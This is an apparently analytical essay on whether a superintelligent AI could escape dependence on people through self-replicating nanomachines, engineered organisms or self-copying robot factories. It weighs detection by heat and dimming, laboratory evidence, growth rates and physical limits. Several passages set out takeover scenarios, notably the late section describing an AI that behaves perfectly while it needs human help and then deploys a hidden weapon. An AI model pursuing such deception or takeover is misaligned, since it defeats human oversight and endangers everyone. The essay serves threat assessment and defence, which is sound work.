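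Yudkowsky agreed with Finney the next day and added that whether an assumption is cautious depends on what it is used to prove. Freitas had assumed that a single bond broken by radiation would disable a machine, which is cautious when arguing that a machine can work but reckless when arguing that no machine can copy itself faster than some limit. The same problem applies to the 100 MJ and the million operations per second. A defender needs numbers that real machines cannot beat, but Drexler chose his so that real machines might well do better.

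### What the heat gives away

Waste heat can help a defender detect self-replicating machines. A population of mass M that uses energy E per kilogram and doubles in time t releases heat at an average rate of ME/t, so for a given mass and efficiency, halving the doubling time doubles the heat output. A tonne of machines that use 100 MJ per kilogram and double every 1,000 seconds would give off 100 megawatts. Spread over half a square kilometre, that is 200 watts per square metre, enough to make the patch tens of degrees hotter than the land around it. Freitas recommended monitoring the whole Earth continuously with infrared satellites.

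Slow growth can hide the machines. If the same tonne doubled once a day, it would give off about 2 watts per square metre, less than the change caused by a passing cloud. Better efficiency would also help to hide them, because at 1 MJ per kilogram even the fast patch would add only 2 watts per square metre.

Solar-powered machines would produce hardly any extra heat, because the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway. They would be detectable because they block sunlight, and Freitas thought instruments could detect a 1 per cent dimming of the sun. In his fastest airborne case, the sky would go completely dark about three and a half hours after the dimming reached that level.

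Freitas was also optimistic about detecting replicators in the sea. He calculated that as little as 20,000 tonnes of them on the ocean floor would warm the water enough for instruments to detect. But he assumed that heat moves through seawater only by conduction. Seawater also mixes, which would spread the heat and make the warming harder to detect.

Finney objected that detecting replicators does not stop them. One of Freitas's proposed defences would use some 10²¹ tiny machines to inspect every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. Finney replied that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the attacking replicators in the same paper were less efficient than green plants. A defender without such machines might be warned of an attack but have no good response.

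### Bacteria, algae and insects

Living things show how fast existing replicators multiply. Freitas gives a doubling time of 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria, and the marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can divide in under ten. The quickest algae double in about two hours in bright light, though a day is more typical. Aphids, among the fastest-breeding insects, can double in about two days. The table shows how long one machine a micrometre across would take to multiply into a tonne of machines (58 doublings) and into a film covering the Earth (88 doublings) if nothing slowed them down.

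| Doubling time | Comparable to | One tonne | Covers the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | Drexler's 1986 replicator | 16 hours | 1 day |
| 20 minutes | *E. coli* in rich broth | 19 hours | 29 hours |
| 2.8 hours | The sunlit film | 7 days | 10 days |
| 1 day | Many algae | 2 months | 3 months |
| 2 days | Aphids | 4 months | 6 months |
| 1 week | | 13 months | 20 months |

*E. coli* has had plenty of time to cover the Earth but has not done so. Food as rich as laboratory broth is rare in nature, and a bacterium in soil may wait weeks or longer between divisions. Viruses and other microbes also constantly kill bacteria. Freitas notes that the fastest bacteria can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. A replicator's best doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how far it will spread. A machine would be more dangerous than bacteria if it could use food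 that they cannot, or if nothing could eat it, even if it copied itself more slowly.

The table also shows why an upper limit on speed is little help. A sunlit machine built like the illustrative film could not double much faster than every three hours, but one fifty times slower would still cover the planet in about 17 months if nothing stopped it. Anyone can check the limit, but a replicator would be catastrophic at speeds far below it. The limit rules out the biosphere being destroyed in an afternoon, but not its being destroyed more slowly.

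Replicators would also have to destroy living matter faster than forests and oceans grow back. Freitas estimates that this would mean removing between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter per year. That minimum gives a defender some reassurance, but the maximum speed is far higher. Slower growth would leave people more time to act, provided that they noticed it. At one doubling a week, a tonne of machines would take about 30 weeks to cover the Earth.

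### Factories that cannot forage

Drexler's later nanofactory designs would need no free-living replicators. According to Foresight Institute, his early work stressed self-replication because he modelled his machines on biology. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Phoenix argued that a factory could make other factories without being able to move about, live off natural resources or mutate. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called this approach simpler and more efficient, and complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted from more serious issues.

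A self-replicating machine that depends on supplied materials and power can still grow exponentially, but only as far as those supplies allow. Drexler's desktop factory, which would produce its own weight every hour, could in principle become 16,800 tonnes of factories in a day if somebody delivered that weight of purified chemicals and the power to process them. Whoever controls those supplies can stop the growth by cutting them off, which wouldn't be possible with a machine that runs on air and sunlight.

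The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix worked, listed what a free-living machine would need besides the ability to build things: a way to move, a protective shell, complete instructions and a computer to read them, and a metabolism that turns random chemicals into usable parts. Freitas and Merkle quote its conclusion that molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of producing such a machine by accident. That seems right, because a part removed from its factory could not function on its own.

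According to the same passage, physics does not appear to forbid building one on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler thought that this would be very difficult, that there was little incentive to do it, and that weapons made in ordinary nanofactories were a bigger worry. Manufacturers and most armies do have little incentive, since they can buy their chemicals, but an AI that wants to survive without human industry would have a stronger one, though it would face the same difficulty.

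## From a permitted design to a first working machine

An AI that wanted a free-living replicator would have to make the first one somehow. People who argue about superintelligence often treat this as a detail to settle once the physics works out, but the scenario depends on four separate claims:

1. Physics allows the machine to exist.
2. Somebody could work out a design that is right in every detail that matters.
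3. Somebody could build the first machine with the tools available today.
4. They could do it quickly, and without anyone noticing in time to stop them.

Yudkowsky's scenario, in which people unwittingly make the first crude device for an AI, requires all four claims to be true, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Drexler's exploratory engineering supports only the claim about physics, because his calculations assume that the arm has already been built.

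Yudkowsky and Soares guess that getting from a design that physics permits to a first working machine is mostly a cognitive challenge. If so, an AI that was good enough at design would find it fairly easy to build the machine. Laboratory results so far are some evidence on whether they are right.

### A physicist checks the record

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined that record in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, and emailed Philip Moriarty about the experimental work. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, had published a four-stage plan: get single reactions to work on diamond, combine them under computer control to build complex structures, run huge numbers of them in parallel, and use all this to build a nanofactory. It expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could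 tell, all of the collaboration's listed publications were theoretical or computational, and only Moriarty's group had done experiments for it.

One paper that titotal examined describes a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool is a small diamond-like cage that holds the pair by two germanium atoms. According to the paper's calculations, the pair would bond to the diamond easily, lowering the energy by about 3 eV. Pulling the tool away is the difficult step, because the pair has less energy if it leaves with the tool than if it stays on the diamond. In simulations of this step, the tool failed to leave its carbon behind four times out of five. A later paper reported that the same tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

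An experiment could have settled the matter, but Moriarty's group gave up on diamond after ten months with only a few poor images. On silicon, experimenters can usually restore a damaged microscope tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to repair the tip on a piece of metal and then bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also take far more work to prepare than silicon ones. Without a clear image, the group could not have told whether a carbon pair had landed on the surface. They moved to silicon and used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

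To titotal, this was typical of attempts to turn a calculation into a device. After placing one carbon pair, researchers would have to place the next, build up a solid structure without the tool getting stuck, find a way to harvest carbon, and supply the machine with power. Each stage would bring its own problems, which they would have to solve one experiment at a time. At the current rate of research, titotal guessed, nanofactories were at least 60 years away if they were possible at all, and probably would not be made of diamond-like material. An AI that tried to build them would stand a good chance of being caught "if we bother to look". Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was "a long, long, loooong way" off.

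The diamond episode is weaker evidence that practical problems would surprise a superintelligence than that they would surprise a team of theorists. According to the post, such problems are nearly impossible to predict "if you aren't a domain expert", but a superintelligence would presumably be an expert in microscopy too. The argument is stronger for problems that no expert has met yet, and a project that goes beyond all previous experiments would probably run into many of them.

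### What the 2026 experiments changed

Cowie and colleagues have since deposited dimers (pairs of carbon atoms) on silicon with a success rate of 93 per cent, so the post's claim that "depositing one measly dimer on a surface turned out to be too hard" is out of date. Moriarty had also told titotal that nobody had used a probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. The team's four-atom carbon chains arguably count as one, though an extremely simple one.

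The post also goes too far in calling the collaboration's tool calculations "completely useless" for building a nanofactory until imaging improved. The tool that worked in 2026 also carries a pair of carbon atoms on germanium, and Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the paper. The theorists seem to have found a promising combination of atoms but chosen a surface that was too difficult.

The main criticism still stands. The company has published no mechanosynthesis on diamond. It reached the first stage of the collaboration's plan three years after the planned completion date for the third, and on an easier material.

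*From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) describes an attempt to use a single pair of atoms on a silicon surface as a switch, which should be the smallest possible of its kind. One atom of each pair sits higher than the other, and a tip can flip the pair by pulling on it. But in hundreds of trials on the surface's natural pattern, the experimenters never flipped one pair without affecting a neighbour, and pushing did not work at all. A memory designed as if the pairs were independent would therefore have corrupted its own data.

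### Replies to the critique

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that the post had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could produce nanofactories in a few years. He accepted that ordinary human science would probably not do it within our lifetimes.

Kokotajlo put the chance that a diamond-like nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80 per cent. titotal put it at no more than 10 per cent, because a single unworkable step would make the whole process fail. Both put the chance that some self-replicator, made of any material, could outdo ordinary life at around 95 per cent or more, although titotal had no idea by how much.

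Kokotajlo guessed that the AIs had a 50 per cent chance of actually achieving some very powerful nanofactory-like system, but only a 5 per cent chance of achieving a diamond-like one. He thought another material would probably be good enough and need far less work. So even for someone who believes the physics, the chance of a diamond-like machine fell from 80 to 5 per cent when the question became what anyone would build. Kokotajlo admitted that he had more or less made up the 50 per cent and suspected that titotal had done the same, and he seems to have been right about both.

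Yudkowsky also commented that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of known ways to build a diamond lattice. (A covalent bond is a strong bond in which atoms share electrons.) The change makes the claim easier to defend but gives up some of the evidence for it. Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that much of the supposed advantage of diamond-like machines comes from their stiffness. Without it, parts drift, steps succeed only some of the time, and the machine needs systems for repair and recycling, much as a cell does. Drexler's calculations about jitter would no longer show that such a machine could work.

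### What a computer can work out in advance

If an AI could simulate its machine accurately enough, it could do most of its testing on a computer. The physical laws are known, but titotal writes that the equations are "just way too hard to solve with 100% accuracy".

The difficulty is that electrons repel one another, so nobody can solve for each one separately. An exact calculation has to consider every way of distributing the electrons among the available orbitals, which are the states they can occupy. For N electrons in M orbitals, with half the electrons spinning each way, the number of arrangements is

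C(M, N/2)²

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Twenty electrons in 20 orbitals have about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ arrangements, which a large computer can handle. Forty in 40 have 1.9 × 10²², more than all the world's computers could store, and 100 in 100 have about 10⁵⁸. The molecule that Cowie and colleagues used as a tool has more than 200 electrons.

Most of these arrangements hardly affect the answer, so chemists use methods that leave them out. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of the electrons plus a correction term that nobody knows exactly. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes a calculation take about eight times as long. With a more accurate method called coupled cluster, doubling the atoms can make it take 128 times as long. Cowie and colleagues applied density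 functional theory only near the reaction and used a faster model for the rest.

A good version of density functional theory typically gets a bond energy wrong by about 0.1 eV. That is only 2 per cent of a 5 eV bond, but the ratio of right to wrong products depends exponentially on energy, so at room temperature a 0.1 eV error changes the predicted ratio by a factor of about 50. A reaction predicted to fail once in a trillion tries might fail once in 20 billion.

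The tool that placed carbon pairs on coated silicon nearly always broke at the bond calculated to be the stronger of the two. But Cowie and colleagues calculated a gap of only 0.06 eV between the competing bonds, and Blue and colleagues calculated 0.03 eV. The two papers' figures for the silicon–carbon bond alone differ by 0.045 eV. The gap between the bonds was too small to predict which would break. The simulation of the whole pull matched the outcome, but Cowie and colleagues published it together with the result, so it is an explanation rather than a successful forecast.

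Calculation is much more useful when the margins are wide. In Blue and colleagues' redesigned tool, the bond holding the head was stronger by a calculated 0.275 eV, and the tool pulled silicon out every time, as they had expected. A designer who needs a gap of 0.7 eV between competing bonds, and knows the calculations may be off by 0.1 or 0.2 eV, can look for reactions with a calculated gap of 0.9 eV. This is like making the arm stiffer than necessary. However, a wider margin leaves fewer reactions to choose from, and it protects only against failures that somebody thought to calculate. Moriarty's group could not have predicted the problems with their tips from bond energies.

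Simulating motion is also slow. A simulation of moving atoms advances by about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds at a time, so one microsecond cycle of Drexler's arm takes a billion steps. If a density functional calculation for each step took a minute, the cycle would take 1,900 years. Programs trained on many such calculations to predict the forces between atoms can run thousands of times faster, but they reproduce the errors in those calculations. They are also less reliable for arrangements of atoms unlike any in their training data, and a new kind of machine would have many such arrangements.

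### Learning from other people's experiments

AlphaFold's success is the best reason to doubt arguments of this sort, since it predicted how proteins fold without simulating every atom. But it depended on experiments. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to a narrow, specialised dataset that scientists had collected over decades. By 2020 the dataset held about 170,000 structures.

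Nothing similar exists for mechanosynthesis. The Canadian company's papers report fewer than 800 trials, covering a handful of reactions, and the company keeps its full data private. An AI could instead train on calculated reactions, generating as many as its computing resources allow, but it would also learn the errors in those calculations.

AI systems have become very good at protein design, where data are plentiful. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a trial in which two versions of the company's AI model Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins. They used specialist design programs and had no scientific guidance after the start. Two outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them (27 per cent) worked. The typical rate is 10 to 15 per cent.

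These figures are impressive, though they are the company's own and it plans further tests to confirm them. Nearly three in four designs still failed. If a device needed ten such proteins and the AI had one try at each, all ten would work about twice in a million attempts. With 30 designs for each protein and a laboratory to identify the ones that worked, success would be almost certain, if the designs failed independently.

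The failures were sometimes correlated. Against one target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, none of 90 designs was a confirmed success. If each had independently had a 27 per cent chance of success, the probability of this would have been less than one in a trillion. On another target, the model that Anthropic considers less capable overall succeeded and the more capable one failed, and the company does not know why. So even in a field with excellent data, a designer can't always tell in advance which problems will be hard.

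In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) made the more ambitious claim that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to Scripps News, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database of DNA, picked out 3,500 enzymes of one family and narrowed them down to 20. Anthropic says similar work can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

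Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes that Claude found the enzyme system independently. He says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matches that research, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He does not claim to know that Anthropic took the work, and thinks it more likely that the company's scientists guided the search more than the announcement suggests. Whoever is right, nobody yet knows what the system does, and finding out will take slow laboratory work. The episode is good evidence that AI can search existing data very fast, but it gives little evidence of how well an AI could build something for which there are no data.

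### A chain of ten stages

A long plan looks unlikely to succeed if every step has to work the first time. If the route to a first machine has ten stages, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, all ten will work only 11 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, the plan succeeds about once in a thousand tries.

This underestimates the chances of a planner that can notice a failure and try again. If each stage gets a second attempt with the same 80 per cent chance, the plan succeeds 66 per cent of the time. A third attempt raises that to 92 per cent.

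But every retry takes time and gives people another chance to notice the project. The table assumes that the AI can retry any number of times, and that each attempt, successful or not, carries a 2 per cent risk that someone notices the project and stops it.

| Chance that an attempt works | All ten stages work first time | Average attempts needed | Finishes without being stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
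| 80% | 11% | 12.5 | 78% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 20 | 67% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 100 | 16% |
| 2% | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 500 | 0.09% |

If stages can be retried, the plan can still work as long as attempts succeed reasonably often. A plan with a 50 per cent chance of success at each stage then does nearly as well as one with an 80 per cent chance, although multiplying the probabilities makes it look a hundred times worse. When most attempts fail, the plan becomes very hard to carry out in secret. A better designer therefore finishes sooner and gives itself away less often.

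Retrying does not help with a stage that nobody can make work. If each stage has a 5 per cent chance of being impossible, the plan has at most a 60 per cent chance of success, however many times the AI retries. If a stage is impossible, the AI needs a route that avoids it. An AI can compare far more routes than people can, and it needs only one that works, so titotal's point that a single unworkable step ruins the process applies to each route separately. But the 90 failed proteins are a warning that trying many versions of an idea helps much less when they all fail for the same reason.

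### The pace of the laboratory

How long all this would take depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a round of protein design takes eight weeks at a computer and three weeks in a laboratory. Cutting the computer work to two days, about what Claude needed, would shorten the round from 77 days to 23, and infinitely fast thinking would shorten it only to 21.

The number of rounds matters more. If each round takes three weeks and depends on the last, 100 rounds take nearly six years, but 20 take about 14 months. Adding laboratories speeds up only the experiments that don't have to wait for each other's results. A superintelligence would presumably learn more from each experiment and so need fewer rounds, but nobody has a good estimate of how many it would need to build a nanofactory.

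In the exchange with Kokotajlo, titotal argued that an AI working in secret would either have to go at the pace of human laboratory workers or need a specialised automated laboratory. People would have to build that laboratory for it, which titotal thought would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences with a whole nation working for them could build one in a year or two, and that people following an AI's instructions would work faster than usual.

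The current state of robotics supports titotal's position. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told reporters that "we aren't really close" to a robot that can do the fiddly one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct. That could change quickly, and Anthropic says it is investing in hardware that would let AI agents operate physical devices safely.

Kokotajlo's version also drops the assumption that the AI would work in secret. As titotal replied, some of the people involved would surely tell others about the plan unless the AIs could control their minds, and AIs that could do that would have little need for nanotechnology. Kokotajlo had similarly conceded that if the machines took ten years or longer, the AIs would probably have better ways of taking over the world.

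## Other routes to the same outcome and the limits they share

If nanomachines took too long to develop, an AI could look for something else to do the same job. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a post on LessWrong, argues that it would not have to look far, so even a complete refutation of Drexler would make little practical difference. The post's writer, who admits to having "little physics knowledge", makes three claims, each a fallback in case the one before it fails:

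1. The range of possible nanomachines is so large that something close to Drexler's designs probably works.
2. If nothing does, an AI could engineer living things that build large machines.
3. If that fails too, robot factories could copy themselves and replace human industry.

An AI needs only one of these to be true in order to do without people, so a critic has to defeat all three.

The writer would give up the first claim only if physicists broadly agreed that Drexler's designs, and everything sufficiently like them, were impossible. Nobody has come close to showing that they are. But we can infer little from a huge range of designs about how soon anyone could find and build one that works, which was the main thing titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed about.

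### Machines that grow

The second claim starts from the fact that molecular machines already build large, useful things. Cells built people, who built power stations and chip factories. DNA can store about 215 petabytes per gram, so the writer imagines an engineered species that carries the plans for a nuclear plant and a chip factory and builds both by instinct. Its spores could multiply quickly even if the machinery took longer to build.

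A small organism could store much less than that figure suggests, because a gram is a lot of DNA. One copy of the human genome holds about 0.8 gigabytes. A microscopic spore could not carry a library of industrial plans, though a seed weighing a few grams could. Building from the plans would be much harder than storing them. People are the only organisms known to have made a chip factory, and they needed a world economy to do it. Even the fastest-growing human populations have taken around twenty years to double. The human example therefore shows that living things can produce an industry, but not that they can do it quickly.

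One commenter preferred insects as the example. Small animals can double their numbers in one to three days on air and cheap feed, and an AI could steer them by radio, so they would not have to think for themselves. A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, so 26 doublings would turn one fly into 67 kilograms of flies in four to eleven weeks. Another commenter replied that this would require much more than real flies can do. Either millions of them would have to join into larger machines without overheating, or each would need skills that no insect has ever had. The reply seems right, since 67 kilograms of flies cannot do the work of a machine tool such as a lathe.

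Engineered biology has one clear advantage over Drexler's machines, which is that it works with random motion and stickiness instead of against them, as Jones recommended. Its main drawback for an AI, as a third commenter noted, is that it offers no obvious way to make GPUs. An AI that killed everyone with a biological weapon would still depend on chips that wear out and power stations that need repair.

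AIs running on today's type of hardware might not be clever enough to design either nanomachines or industrial insects. If they needed far more computing power first, somebody would have to build it in ordinary factories, which could take years.

### A metal shed that copies itself

The third claim is by far the strongest. Human industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, with people doing part of the work. If robots could do that part, the whole system would be a self-replicator. The post calls this "very obviously physically possible", which seems right. It is less clear how small such a system could be or how fast it could grow.

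The post takes its growth rate from Carl Feynman, who described a small self-copying workshop in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*. His "Autofac" is a shed that measures about a metre on each side and weighs about 50 kilograms. It contains a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a milling machine, a lathe, an oven and other tools, all at about a fifth of their normal size. An AI in a distant data centre runs it. Given a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, it builds a second Autofac in about a month.

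Carl Feynman estimates the copying time like this:

1. A machinist would take about a year to make all the machines in a machine shop. He worked this out from the weight and price of the machines, and a professional machinist agreed.
2. Machines a fifth of the size work five times as fast, by the same scaling rule that Drexler used for his arms.
3. The robot never sleeps or rests, which makes it four times as fast again.
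4. The robot is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.

The result is 1 × ⅕ × ¼ × 2, or a tenth of a year, about five weeks. At that rate, one Autofac becomes a thousand in a year and a billion in three. Carl Feynman imagines putting them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where they would have about a third of the world's industrial capacity. He ends his list of uses for them with a joke about handing control to an AI.

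All four numbers are rough. A commenter on the substitution post guessed that copying a machine shop would take more like five years, much of it spent on repetitive work such as making screws, and his guess left out the parts a machine shop can't make. If he meant five years of one person's work, the Autofac would need six months to copy itself, and the billion machines would take 15 years. A robot ten times slower than a machinist, instead of twice as slow, would have the same effect. Estimates for larger replicators vary even more. Freitas and Merkle list a design for a 443-ton space probe that would take 53.7 years to copy itself.

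Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* attributes the lack of serious engineering work on such compact machines to a "giggle factor." The five-week figure is therefore one person's careful guess, and no one has tested it by building an Autofac.

### The parts that come from elsewhere

Carl Feynman acknowledges the other weakness, which is that an Autofac can reproduce itself only because the economy supplies the difficult parts. He writes that the smallest technological system capable of physically reproducing itself is "the entire economy". He estimates that an Autofac's inputs are 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including all the electronics.

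Making the steel is the easy part, but even steel production has a minimum scale. A small batch of molten metal loses heat too fast, so he guesses that a steel mill must melt at least a cubic metre at a time. One such mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs, so a colony could make its own steel, though an isolated Autofac could not.

The last 2 per cent comes in a "starter pack" weighing about a kilogram. A billion Autofacs would need a billion packs, half of them during the final five-week doubling. That is about 14 million a day, or roughly four times the world's smartphone production. Anyone who stopped the deliveries would stop the growth, as with Drexler's desktop factory.

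*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which considers industry in space, treats the same problem more generally. If existing plant produces new plant at a rate u per year, owners reinvest a share β of it, and a fraction δ wears out, the stock of plant grows at a rate of

βu − δ

With u = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it grows at 40 per cent a year and doubles in about 21 months. But the condition must hold for each type of part separately, because surplus steel cannot replace missing motors or electronics. Robots could therefore put up tanks and towers and install imported equipment long before they could make the working parts inside.

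Chip production would probably take the longest to set up. A leading chip factory costs more than $10 billion, takes years to build, and depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. An AI could put this off by stockpiling chips or using simpler ones in its robots, but to outlast human industry it would eventually have to make its own.

An Autofac also needs power. It uses 3 kilowatts continuously, or about 9,500 megajoules per copy. That is roughly 190 megajoules per kilogram, twice Drexler's figure for a process not designed to save energy. In a LessWrong discussion of *the industrial explosion*, a commenter argued that energy needs set a longer minimum doubling time for a solar-powered factory. The arithmetic supports this for present technology. Today's solar panels take roughly a year to produce the energy used to make them. If all their output went into making more panels, the number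 of panels would double in about eight months, and any energy spent on robots would lengthen that. Doubling in five weeks is possible only if the electricity comes from an outside source or panels come to take far less energy to make.

A commenter on the substitution post asked why anyone expects a jump from no artificial replicator to one that outgrows civilisation, without an intermediate stage in which machines mostly copy themselves but still need processed inputs. He thought ordinary machine shops were already close to that stage. They seldom copy themselves because they belong to a world economy that can grow faster than any isolated shop.

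### How fast a whole industry could grow

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought calls a rough note, predicts three stages of change across the whole economy. In the first, AIs direct human workers and perhaps raise physical output tenfold. Robots then take over the physical work, and tiny machines come last.

For the robot stage, Forethought uses two methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. In 2022, American manufacturers added value worth about half of their physical capital, so at that rate they would need two years to replace it all. Good AI management might halve that time. The other method calculates how long a robot would take to earn back its price. A $100,000 robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as an average labourer, would do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Building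 the extra factories would lengthen this to between one and two years, and cheap AI planning would bring it back to about one.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets six months from a similar calculation. But once a robot has earned its price, that money can pay for another only if some factory has spare capacity, and a fast-growing industry would lack new factories. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models production organised by people separately from robots building robots, because there is data only for the former.

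Growth would probably speed up. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. If the same were true of robots, and cheaper robots meant proportionally faster growth, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. After 18 doublings and just under six years, the stock of robots would double in less than a week. Forethought thinks the eventual limit could be days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This assumes that no mine, port or chip factory slows growth.

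This route could therefore start slowly and still finish quickly. The robots could also build the laboratories and computers that an AI might use to develop nanomachines after all.

### What each route gives an AI

In Yudkowsky's scenario, nanomachines replace human industry, act fast, stay hidden until it is too late, and start from almost nothing. The other routes do some of these things well and others badly.

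| Route | Replaces human industry | Speed | Stays hidden | Starts from little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-living nanomachines, if they work | Only if they can also make chips | Hours to days per doubling | Yes, until they dim the sky or heat the ground | One tiny machine, after a long laboratory project |
| Engineered living things | No known way to make chips | Minutes to days per doubling | Probably, if they look like ordinary life | A few cells, after laboratory work |
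| Living things that build machines | In principle | Fast spores, slow machinery | Only at first | A seed and an enormous design effort |
| Self-copying robot factories | Yes, once they make their own electronics | Five weeks with supplied parts, or about a year for a whole industry | No | Needs years of supplies from the world economy |

The third fallback still supports the conclusion that an AI could eventually do without people, but not that it could strike suddenly, without a prior buildup. The post's title therefore overstates the case, because Drexler being wrong would affect how much warning we would get, even if it would not affect whether machines could replace us.

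The writer's partial answer is that the first self-copying machines might come from an ordinary factory or grow in secret, then keep multiplying exponentially after people noticed them. This helps with small machines, but twenty doublings of the Autofac would take nearly two years, and the resulting million sheds would use 3 gigawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors produce. People would notice that load on the grid long before the machines made up a serious share of world industry.

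However, an AI could divide the four jobs among different technologies. It could openly build a robot industry with human help, then use a quick, hidden weapon that would have been suicidal while it still needed human workers. In the table, robot factories would do the first job and another route would do the rest. This combination seems more worrying than any single route, and it needs no diamond machinery.

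### Several chances to notice

One commenter was more hopeful because robot factories are visible, and almost everyone is smart enough to notice robotic security guards and work out what is happening. If an AI were only slightly smarter than people and had nothing better than factories, he thought, humanity might get "two or three shots at alignment" (making the AI want what we want) instead of one.

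He also saw why people might waste them. People could see the factories without knowing what they were for. An AI that needed years of human cooperation would have good reason to behave perfectly and to promote robotic production to investors and governments. Alignment would appear to have worked on the first attempt, and people would learn otherwise only when the factories could run without human help.

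Suppose defenders get three chances to recognise and stop the danger, each with a 50 per cent probability of success. If the chances are independent, they succeed 88 per cent of the time. If a deception that fools them once will fool them every time, three chances are no better than one, and they succeed only 50 per cent of the time. Extra time helps most when people use it to look in different ways, for instance by examining the AI itself as well as counting its factories.

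A slow route would also give the AI time to reconsider. Another commenter suggested that early AIs might be as worried as people ought to be about building something smarter than themselves, and insist on slowing down. That is possible, but it would be unwise to plan on it.

### Physical limits that apply to everyone

Some limits apply to every route in the table and to any route nobody has thought of yet. These limits are well established, but most restrict very little on the scale of one planet.

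**The speed of light.** Light would take about 0.07 seconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres along the Earth's surface from one side to the other, and no signal can travel faster. A chip running at a billion cycles per second would go through 67 million cycles in that time, so the parts of an AI spread across several continents would have to make many decisions separately. But human defenders take minutes or days to respond, so the delay gives them no useful advantage.

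Conservation of energy means that an AI needs a source of power. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, more than 8,000 times what humanity uses, so an AI limited to sunlight could outgrow human industry many times over before running short. The law is more useful to a defender early on, when the AI still draws its power from a grid that people control.

**Waste heat.** Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, which can limit the growth of fast replicators that feed on living matter. A robot industry as large as our own would be far below that limit. It would release about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with the 240 watts the planet absorbs from the sun. This heat alone would warm the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree.

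**The minimum energy of computation.** In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An AI chip that uses 700 watts to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second spends 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules on each. If every operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. The limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could run its steps backwards might in principle avoid most of it, though nobody has made a practical one. Engineers will run into other problems long before this one, and a defender can't count on it to keep an AI stupid.

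These laws set absolute limits on what any agent can do, even one we cannot comprehend, but nearly everything a defender fears is well within those limits.

### What chaos does to a plan

Chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in some systems, is a more interesting case because it limits prediction at an everyday scale. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, derived the fivefold growth of error from simple geometry. When a ball bounces between round disks of radius R with gaps of length L, an uncertainty d in its path becomes, after N bounces, at least

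(2L/R)ᴺ d

For disks of radius 2 centimetres that are 5 centimetres apart, 2L/R is 5, so an error grows about fivefold with each bounce. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, because 5⁴ is 625. Quantum uncertainty would limit even perfect instruments.

The weather is a more practical example. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than the historical average for the place and season. A superintelligence could extend this limit somewhat, but each extra day would require multiplying its accuracy. It might still predict weather statistics very well.

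Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably also makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make it harder for an AI to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They have evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks, but they leave open how much of it persists in a whole brain. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this idea to familiar stories in which an AI says something to its keeper that slightly changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets, starting a long chain of events that ends in disaster. Chaos is a strong objection to such stories because each step adds error and the AI cannot make corrections along the way.

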